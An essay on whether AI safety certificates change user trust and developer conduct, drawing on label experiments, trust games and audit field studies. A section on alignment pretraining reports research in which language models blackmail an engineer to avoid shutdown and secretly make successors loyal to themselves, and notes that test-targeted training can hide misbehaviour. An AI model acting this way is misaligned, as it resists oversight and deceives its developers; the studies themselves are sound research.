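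After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The system's reliability mattered most. When the system performed badly, the certificate indirectly lowered trust further, because people had expected more of the system (an "expectation violation" in psychology). A certified company may therefore lose more trust than an uncertified one when customers discover the same fault. In the simple model of a developer's incentives, that would be a reason to do the safety work, provided customers can discover the fault.

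OwnYourAI also found that when the system was unreliable, the certificate led people to follow its correct advice more often. The paper presents this as more appropriate reliance, but the measure counts only the cases in which the advice was right. If a certificate made people more willing to follow any advice, their score on this measure would rise, but they would also accept more wrong advice.

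The FinBot experiment found no clear sign of the same backlash. Participants learned that their adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. Trust fell after a loss, but it fell no further for the certified or proven FinBot than for the plain one. This need not contradict the bacteria study, because the FinBot certificate had not raised trust.

The investment result had a very large effect, even though participants had read that market conditions were partly responsible for it. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, and participants rated the adviser's dependability 4.9 out of 7 compared with 3.4. A few good or bad years are weak evidence of an investment program's quality, but people gave them far more weight than a mathematical proof. Experience can therefore outweigh a label even when it isn't better evidence.

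*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a 2026 experiment in which people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree. Some of them saw a warning about this. Two explicit warnings lowered trust by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, while a plain notice that the chatbot was an AI did not lower it measurably. Participants who saw a warning felt just as understood as those who didn't, and the warnings had little effect on how far the advice swayed them. People may respond differently to a certificate, which reassures rather than warns, but the result is a reason not to assume that a change in stated trust brings an equal change in behaviour.

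### Badges that help people choose

In most of these experiments, people judged one system at a time. Buyers can usually compare several, and a label might help them pick a better one even if it doesn't make them trust AI more overall. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a small version of Akerlof's market for lemons.

Erlei and colleagues asked 330 participants to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a photograph showed skin cancer. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

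Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy badge showing how well each system had done in tests. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, because poor data made their test results a bad guide to how they performed in use. Any system with a low score was therefore bad. The table shows how much the badge would have improved the choices of someone who picked at random among the high scorers, and how much participants' choices actually improved.

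| Bad systems out of ten | High scorers | Share of high scorers that are bad | Correct answers from a random high scorer | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 good, 1 bad | 13% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 good, 2 bad | 33% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 good, 3 bad | 75% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The badges changed which AI systems people chose, but not how often they handed decisions to one. They cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system by about 90% when three systems in ten were bad, and by about 55% when nine in ten were. A questionnaire about trust in AI would probably not have detected this benefit.

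The bottom row of the table shows that true claims can mislead. Every badge in the experiment reported a genuine test result, but when bad systems were common, most of the high scorers were bad. Anyone who relied on a randomly chosen high scorer would have done worse than by tossing a coin. A certificate that careless CV tools can also earn has the same weakness, which grows with the number of careless tools on the market.

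One group also saw the quality of each system's data, so they could identify the single good system with certainty. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions to it, and earned about a fifth less than they could have. Some people may overrate their own judgement or prefer to decide for themselves.

The simulated sellers could not respond by changing their quality or price, so the experiment shows that badges help people choose among existing systems. In a real market, makers of bad systems might improve them, leave, or learn to score well on the test.

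### Faults that experience does not reveal

Participants in the simulated market found out after every decision whether the answer was right, which is much better feedback than recruiters get. Even so, they learned little about how common bad systems were. They overestimated the number when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and their estimates hardly improved over 30 rounds.

Recruiters would soon notice some faults in a CV tool. If it ranked a forklift driver with no licence first for a driving job, the recruiter would see the mistake from that one CV. Repeated mistakes like this would probably outweigh any certificate, much as unreliable results did in the bacteria study.

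Bias is harder to see because it may not appear in any single result. Suppose 300 of the retailer's 2,000 applicants have an employment gap and are, on average, as suitable as the rest. A fair ranking would put about 15 of them in the top 100, but the faulty tool puts 11 there. All 100 CVs the recruiter reads are good. To suspect anything, she would have to count the gaps among all 2,000 applicants. Even then, a fair ranking would produce 11 or fewer about one time in six by chance.

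For faults like this, the certificate could remain the main evidence as long as the recruiters use the tool. Its effect on trust and vigilance might then last, instead of fading as it did in the bacteria study. This is an inference from experiments on other tasks. The hiring scenarios described above cast participants as applicants, who have no ranking to check. A direct test would give recruiters a ranked list with some excellent CVs planted below the cut-off, show half the recruiters a certificate, and count how many of the lower CVs each group opened.

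OwnYourAI also summarises another set of interviews, in which experts and lay people agreed that high-risk AI needs real-world testing and frequent re-checks. For medicine, the experts wanted certifiers to assess the doctor and the AI system as a team. A certifier who did the same for the CV tool would test it with recruiters who read only the top 100 CVs, and count the good applicants that the tool and the recruiters together miss.

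## Experiments on the trusted party: does being trusted or described as safe change behaviour

In most label experiments, the system could not react to being trusted. The people who make a system can react, and so can a language model that learns from text about AI, though in a different way. The most ambitious defence of compliance claims is that being trusted makes a party more trustworthy. If so, a declaration that at first changed only users' beliefs could later come true, even if nobody checked it.

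The value of customers' trust cancelled out in the earlier calculation of when safety work pays, because the company got that value whether or not it did the work. But if the company's staff hate to let down people who trust them, they have another reason to do the work, and that reason gets stronger as customers trust them more.

### Why people might repay trust

The philosopher Philip Pettit described such a mechanism in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995). Suppose a shopkeeper leaves a new assistant alone with the till. Her open reliance on him shows that she thinks well of him. Most people want others to think well of them, and he would lose her good opinion if he took the money. He therefore has a reason to be honest even if he feels no loyalty to her. The "cunning" in the title refers to the way a rather self-regarding desire can lead someone to act as a virtuous person would.

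Victoria McGeer's *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008) describes a less calculating kind of trust. She argued that hope can make it rational to trust someone beyond the evidence. Parents who leave a teenager in charge of the house for the weekend may be unsure how it will go. By hoping, they show him the responsible person he could be, and he may try to live up to it. They can also tell him what they hope, whereas the shopkeeper would spoil the effect if she told her assistant she was counting on his vanity.

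### A trust game with real money

Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, looked for this effect among 80 people in Oxford. A "truster" chose whether to trust a "trustee", who chose at the same time whether to fulfil or violate any trust placed in him. If she trusted him and he fulfilled that trust, each gained £3. If he violated it, he gained £4.50 and she lost £3, so fulfilling her trust cost him £1.50. Everyone played four rounds, each with a different partner, and could not build a reputation.

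The researchers also measured how trusted each trustee felt. Before choosing, each truster stated, from 0 to 100%, how likely she thought her partner was to fulfil. The trustee saw the average statement of the three other trusters in the session, so his partner had no reason to exaggerate. He then guessed what she had stated, and this guess was the measure. Both earned more for accuracy.

The game had three versions, which differed only in what happened if the truster withheld her trust. The last two columns give estimates from a statistical model fitted to the trustees' choices.

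| Version | Result if the truster withholds | Trustees who fulfilled | Estimate if he thinks she puts the chance at 0% | Estimate if he thinks she puts it at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | She gets £0, he gets £3 | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Kind | She gets £0, he gets £0 | 40% | 21% | 70% |
| Needy | She loses £1.50, he gets £0 | 52% | 21% | 92% |

In the gratuitous version, an honest trustee gained nothing from being trusted, since he would have had £3 anyway, and the final estimates show no response to trust. He did respond when being trusted benefited him, and most strongly when the truster also needed to take the risk.

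Even then, trust was only partly self-fulfilling. According to the fitted curve for the kind version, a trustee who thinks his partner is 90% sure of him will fulfil about 65% of the time. In the needy version he will do so about 88% of the time, which nearly justifies her confidence. At the actual rates of fulfilment, someone in the kind version who always trusted would have lost an average of 60p a round.

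The cause might also run the other way, because a trustee who already intends to be honest may assume that his partner expects honesty. Bacharach and colleagues reply that this would produce the same curve in all three versions, but the evidence that the curves differ is not very strong. The difference between the kind and needy versions is borderline, and trustees responded to trust in the gratuitous version too in a fuller model that included the weaker variables the researchers later dropped.

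Later experiments gave conflicting results. In *Trust Responsiveness and Beliefs*, Guerra and Zizzo found that the effect persisted when they did not pass on the trusters' beliefs, or did not ask for beliefs at all. In *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?* (2009), Sapienza and Zingales found that people behave less honestly when they see that others expect little of them. But in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues told people directly what their partners expected, and found almost no relation between those expectations and how generously people behaved. Some people probably repay trust because they feel trusted, but nobody has firmly established how many.

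### From a person to a company

The software company that makes the CV tool sees its customers' trust mostly through licence renewals and usage figures. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, doubted that people who know each other only online have good grounds for trust, since they can neither judge each other's character nor count on each other's desire for esteem. The Oxford results suggest that anonymity doesn't rule out trustworthy behaviour, because the players sat behind screens and 40% of trustees still fulfilled the trust placed in them. But each trustee knew that his choice could cost one particular person in the room £3. An engineer who doesn't fix the tool's fault with employment gaps mainly harms the applicants, not the retailer that trusted the company.

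A company also divides the decision among several people. The head of sales enjoys the customers' good opinion, an engineer knows about the fault, and the finance director refuses to pay for two months of repairs, so none of them has to feel personally responsible for letting anyone down. Pettit's mechanism may work better in a firm of 60 people whose founders know the retailer's recruiters by name. Even there, the founders can keep the recruiters' good opinion by hiding the fault instead of repairing it.

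McGeer's mechanism fits a declaration even less well. The parents' trust challenges the teenager because everyone knows he has yet to prove himself. A recruiter who accepts a declaration of conformity thinks the company has already done the work, so she isn't hoping it will prove itself.

Bacharach and colleagues suggest that offering people money to behave well can backfire, because it shows that nobody expected them to do so otherwise. Companies might read inspections the same way, which is a possible argument against strict oversight. But in the kind version of the game, even trustees who felt fully trusted would have cheated about 30% of the time to gain £1.50. A regulator would need much better evidence than this before relying on trust to make a company spend €2 million on safety work.

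### Teaching a model how AI behaves

Researchers can change what a language model learns about AI and see whether its behaviour changes. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. When a developer then tells it to act as an AI assistant, it draws on what that text contained about AI assistants. If much of the text describes machines that deceive their owners, the model may behave like them, even if it doesn't care about anyone's opinion. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misalignment" means acting against what developers and users intend.

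Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. All four learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and their training data was meant to differ only in the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most documents about AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

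The researchers built these documents around 2,671 test questions, each of which gave an AI system in a difficult situation a good and a bad option. In one, the system is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. For every question, other language models wrote thousands of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI faced a similar choice, picked one option and had reasons for rejecting the other. The researchers also set aside 1,503 questions based on a textbook and produced no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

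| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples also worked on questions that no documents covered, so the model had not just memorised answers. Those questions still had the same two-option format and dealt with similar dangers. The bad examples had a much weaker effect, and only on the questions they matched.

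Developers usually train a model further before release to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text then chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the one trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

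But the model with added bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This does not fit the simple idea that a model becomes whatever its training text describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to examples of bad conduct may make such conduct easier to train away later.

### Larger models and harder tests

Picking the better of two options in a quiz is much easier than behaving well in a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three further in reasoning, but not in safety.

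On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though closer together. In realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acts as an agent, training on the good documents had no consistent advantage over training on the bad ones. The copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies trained on documents about AI behaviour did at least as well in conversation as the third, so the subject of the documents may have mattered more than whether the behaviour in them was good or bad.

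Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used texts about the company's "constitution", which sets out how its Claude models should behave, along with stories about admirable AI systems. In a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

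Anthropic's and OpenAI's results are compatible. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good conduct at length, and its later training reinforced that conduct, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Descriptions of good conduct may help a model learn from later safety training but may not be able to replace it.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training opposes earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about it. In one set of documents, dispatchers follow a charter that shares out work fairly and ignores price. They then trained the largest model on 8,192 sample decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the samples did not show whether fairness or price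 mattered. When fairness and price later conflicted, the model chose the crew the charter favoured 90% of the time.

The researchers repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the samples, or 2%, with decisions that broke the charter to save money. The model now chose the charter's crew only 13% of the time. It also became more sensitive to price, choosing that crew less often as it became more expensive.

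In another experiment, the sample decisions demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on the charter documents raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions of dispatchers who followed them.

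### Whether a certificate could have the same effect

Suppose the CV tool runs on a language model. Its declaration of conformity doesn't describe a ranking system noticing an employment gap and treating the applicant fairly. Tice and colleagues used about 2,800 documents with scenes of that kind for every question. If general descriptions work less well than examples, a single sheet that describes no conduct is unlikely to change the model's behaviour.

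The company also signs the declaration after the model's training is over, so the declaration cannot affect the model it describes. A later model might learn from it, since declarations go into a public EU database and developers collect training text from the web. But it would be a tiny part of that model's training text, and it would describe a different product.

Words can still influence a finished model if they are in its instructions. In the study by Tice and colleagues, models chose the bad option less often when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The company could likewise tell its tool that it is a certified fair recruiter. None of these experiments put a certificate in the instructions, though, and telling the tool how to treat employment gaps seems more sensible.

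A more plausible route is for the company to train the model on the requirements before it signs. This could improve the model, or only its test results. Anthropic trained its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on situations similar to the blackmail test, and the rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in very different situations, that model still misbehaved far more often than a later one whose training concentrated on principles. They warn that training so close to a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A company could easily train this way if the certifier published its questions.

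Asking the model about its principles would not help the certifier much either. Baines and colleagues questioned the dispatcher that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time. Both knew the rules and endorsed them about equally often. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to have them assign voyages where the fair crew costs more.

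## Field studies from other industries: do certified firms behave differently

Certifiers have worked in other industries for decades, and researchers have compared certified factories and websites with uncertified ones. Real firms have to apply, pay and sometimes change how they work to get certified, so these field studies can test whether certification changes a firm's conduct, which the label experiments could not.

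### Selection and treatment effects

Suppose certified CV-screening tools wrongly reject 7% of good applicants and uncertified ones reject 12%. Certification could have improved the tools (a treatment effect), or better companies could have been more likely to apply for certification (a selection effect). A retailer choosing a tool doesn't need to know which, since the certified tools are better in either case. But a regulator considering compulsory certification does need to know, because if the difference is all selection, the requirement would cost every company money without improving any tools.

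One way to separate the two effects is to compare how much each group changed over time. Suppose that before any company applied for certification, the tools that later got certified rejected 10% of good applicants and the others rejected 13%. The first group has since improved by three points and the second by one. This suggests that certification caused two points of today's five-point difference and that the other three existed already. The calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the certified companies would have improved by only one point without certification. If they applied because they had just hired an excellent head of testing, they might have improved by three points anyway.

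Researchers can also match each certified company with an uncertified one of similar size, age and past performance. Matching accounts only for recorded differences, which probably don't include how skilled the head of testing is. Random assignment also accounts for unrecorded differences, apart from those that arise by chance. Researchers can rarely randomise which companies get certified, but they can sometimes randomise how auditors check them.

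### A privacy seal that attracted bad websites

Comparing certified and uncertified firms at one moment cannot separate selection from treatment, but it can show whether certified firms behave better. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) made this comparison for TRUSTe, an American organisation that sold websites a privacy seal, which Microsoft and eBay both displayed.

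Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its robots visited websites, gave each one a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor's tests marked 5.4% of those with the TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. About one trustworthy site in 590 had the seal, compared with one untrustworthy site in 264, so seeing the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less.

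One certified site, Maxmoolah, promised free gifts, and an email address submitted to it received 485 messages a week. Another certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that could install itself without consent and disguise itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

Edelman explains the result by adverse selection, the process that drives good cars out of the used-car market in Akerlof's model. Sites wanted the seal because visitors trusted it, and a bad site could get it almost as easily as a good one. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman adds that certifiers earn a fee only when they issue a certificate.

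Edelman suggests that some visitors were slow to notice the seal's decline, even if others learned to ignore it. Its first holders were respectable companies, and their reputation made the seal attractive to worse ones. None of the 61 sites that held it in July 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006 did. The comparison rests on the assumption that any site that behaved badly when SiteAdvisor's robots visited had always done so. If some sites became worse after they joined, that change accounts for part of the trend, rather than worse sites joining.

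TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation programme would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". It also said that Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah had left the programme. The two organisations also measured different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's automated tests. This is a reasonable defence of TRUSTe's assessors, but it does not help a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

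A rival seal from BBBOnLine required detailed evaluation and membership of a local Better Business Bureau. Three of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy. With so few bad sites, the low rate could be due to chance, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate linked the seal to lower trustworthiness. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

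In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, brought a case against TRUSTe. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000. So even a site that deserved its seal at first could have changed its practices without TRUSTe noticing.

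### Management standards and better firms

The evidence on ISO's management standards is more favourable. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, specifies what procedures an organisation must have but doesn't limit its emissions. ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same procedural approach to AI. Enforcement of ISO 14001 is also weak. In *Covenants with weak swords*, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for other facility characteristics.

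Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, also studied about 3,700 facilities and concluded that joining ISO 14001 improves compliance with government regulations. They think of certified firms as members of a club with a shared reputation. A firm that cuts pollution on its own may get little credit, while a member benefits from a reputation that customers and officials already recognise. The theory fits TRUSTe's early years, but a club soon loses its good reputation if it admits anyone who pays.

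*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* lists studies on both sides of the debate over whether these systems help facilities control their environmental impact. Self-selection is hard to rule out, because a manager who cares about pollution may both seek certification and buy better filters.

ISO 9001 is the corresponding standard for quality management. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, examined nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar companies that did not. They matched companies on a propensity score, an estimate of how likely a company was to adopt the standard given its recorded characteristics. According to their appendix, only about six companies in a thousand adopted it in any one year, which left many possible matches for each adopter.

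Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and payroll than surviving non-adopters. This is good evidence that ISO 9001 companies do better than others that look the same in the data. But a company's prospects can influence whether it adopts the standard. A company that expects to close next year will not spend money on a certificate, and one that expects a large order may adopt the standard because the customer insists on it.

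Even if certification caused all of the growth, the company's products may be no better than before. Customers may buy more because they trust the certificate, and a company with more customers is less likely to fail. Sales and survival figures are therefore not enough to tell whether quality improved. The emissions studies are more useful because a customer's good opinion of a factory does not reduce its emissions.

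### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. The grades came from the county's health inspections, but each of the county's 88 cities decided whether to make restaurants post them. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. They also found that diners switching to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the health improvement, so the restaurants themselves had apparently become cleaner.

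The estimated 20% drop in hospital admissions became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the public debates over adoption that it identified.

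Ho and colleagues had wanted to build on the original study in a Seattle trial, but they found that its result did not hold up. The study covered 1995 to 1999 and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, with other digestive disorders as a second comparison. Just before that period, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California, and it seems to have come mainly from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch. Producers responded with testing and vaccination, and infections fell across the region. Northern California did not see the same fall because it had not had the outbreak.

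The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades start in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. This is a placebo test, so a sound method should show no effect. The analysis showed a drop in hospital admissions of about a quarter, much the same as when they repeated it for Los Angeles.

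Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still clear when they compared Los Angeles with central and Northern California, though not when they compared it with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have affected neighbouring counties too, for example if a restaurant chain cleaned all its kitchens. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data, which include the peak of the outbreak, removes the effect. The rule is also unlikely to explain the fall in cases in 1998, which was 41% in Orange County, where the rule did not apply, but only 20% in Los Angeles.

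Ho and colleagues did not re-examine inspection scores or customer demand, so the dispute does not affect the other two findings. But higher scores may reflect more lenient inspectors as well as cleaner kitchens. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in how grading worked. According to the Transparency Policy Project (2015), these included grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

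Better evidence that customers respond comes from San Francisco, where researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to earn a second one, which suggests that some improved.

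### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could randomise the auditing itself. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

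Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer that many auditors did not take all the measurements. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys soon afterwards found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

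Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to redesign the system and tested the new version on 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the following changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
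- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more (up to 52,500 rupees, compared with 35,000 for the least accurate).

Under the old system, about 29% of all pollution readings falsely showed compliance. The changes cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more violations at the factories in the new one. The same auditors reported more truthfully when their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest ones.

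Factories in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they believe the high readings were genuine.

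Pollution fell, but the proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. It was 57% under the old system and about three points higher under the new one, a difference that could be chance. A pass-or-fail certificate would therefore not have shown nearly all of the improvement. Compliance probably changed so little because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and they could greatly reduce both their pollution and their risk of punishment without complying.

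The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped as soon as the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus may have mattered. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that auditors and the engineers who re-checked their work might eventually have learned to collude.

Gujarat adopted the study's main idea statewide. According to 3ie, which funded the study, the regulator's revised scheme of January 2015 cited the findings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that now assigns auditors at random, so that neither the factory nor the regulator can choose a friendly one.

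### Paper compliance and ritual

The old Gujarat system is a good example of what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a rule on paper but doesn't change its daily practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), arguing that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. Following these structures closely would often interfere with the work, so organisations keep them separate from daily practice and discourage close inspection. At our software company, a fairness committee might meet every quarter and keep careful minutes while the engineers release each update without waiting for its opinion.

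In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power made a related argument about auditors. They cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they increasingly examine its own systems of control. The organisation then puts its effort into having systems that auditors can examine. The audit can become a ritual that reassures everyone involved, even though nobody has established whether the work is any good. Power also worried about the opposite of decoupling, where staff organise their work around the audit and neglect whatever it does not measure.

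Both arguments apply to AI, because an auditor of management systems could confirm that the fairness committee exists and that its minutes are in order without testing the tool on any CVs.

Facilities certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard covers procedures and has little enforcement power. This is evidence against the view that such systems are always for show. Some of the difference may be due to selection, but if certificates were only for show, dirty facilities would have had as much reason to get one as clean ones, as happened with TRUSTe.

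The Gujarat trial suggests that whether audits become a ritual depends on incentives. The law, the forms and many of the audit firms stayed the same, but the audits went from largely fictional to mostly accurate once the factories stopped paying for them and somebody checked the results. However, these audits reported a quantity that an engineer can measure at a chimney. When nobody can measure the result, a second auditor can only check whether the first followed the procedure, which is much closer to what Power feared.

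### What the better schemes have in common

| Scheme | What the checkers examined | Who paid them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | Mainly applicants' own assessments | The website | Certified sites were worse than others |
| ISO 14001 | Management procedures | The facility | Certified facilities cut emissions more, perhaps partly through selection |
| Los Angeles grades | Kitchens | The county | Scores rose, but the drop in illness did not hold up |
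| Gujarat, old system | Pollution, often without proper measurements | The factory | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat, new system | Pollution, with a fifth of readings re-checked | A central fund | Far fewer false readings, and less pollution from the dirtiest factories |

The schemes with the clearest effects measured outcomes, kept the checker's pay independent of the result, and checked again later. The restaurant studies also show that a grade influences customers when they see it while choosing where to eat. No scheme in the table had all of these features. Gujarat's factories improved without a public grade, so a scheme can work without one if a regulator acts on the reports.

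Penalties may matter as much as anything on that list. Accurate audits changed the behaviour of factories that risked losing their electricity, but had little visible effect on the rest. Public ratings may also work partly by prompting officials to act. In the neighbouring state of Maharashtra, the regulator publishes star ratings for large polluters, and J-PAL reports pilot results suggesting that a rated factory is more likely to receive a legal notice.

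### What AI systems allow

Independent payment would be the easiest feature to copy, because nothing about AI prevents it. Providers could pay into a fund, and an authority could assign assessors by lot, as Gujarat's software does. But the EU procedure for recruitment tools involves no outside assessor, so the fund would have nobody to pay yet. There may also be few qualified assessors at first, which would make random assignment less useful because a medical imaging specialist might be assigned a CV-screening tool.

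Repeat checks are in some ways easier for software than for factories. An assessor could run thousands of paired CVs through the tool overnight, without visiting anyone, and keep a copy of the tested version to settle later arguments. But the company may have released a new version by the time of the re-check. In Gujarat the re-check typically took place ten days after the audit, and a difference between the two readings was good evidence of a false report. With a CV tool, the company could blame the difference on the latest update. A useful certificate would therefore name a version, and the assessor would need to repeat the core tests after each significant release. TRUSTe's missed recertifications suggest that someone should also check that the assessor does so.

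Factories in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance under both audit systems, so they could run their filters on those days. A software company could similarly give a known assessor a better version than its customers get, so the assessor should preferably test through an ordinary customer's account.

Outcomes are harder to measure for AI systems. A factory's limit for particles is 150 milligrams per cubic metre regardless of who lives nearby, but a CV tool's error rate depends on who applies and on how many CVs the recruiters read. Some properties stay the same from one customer to the next, such as whether the tool ranks a CV lower because of an employment gap. For the rest, an assessor would have to test the tool where customers use it, just as Los Angeles graded restaurants rather than the companies that made their ovens. General-purpose models are the hardest case because their makers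 cannot list all the uses in advance, so a particular customer would learn little from a single grade.

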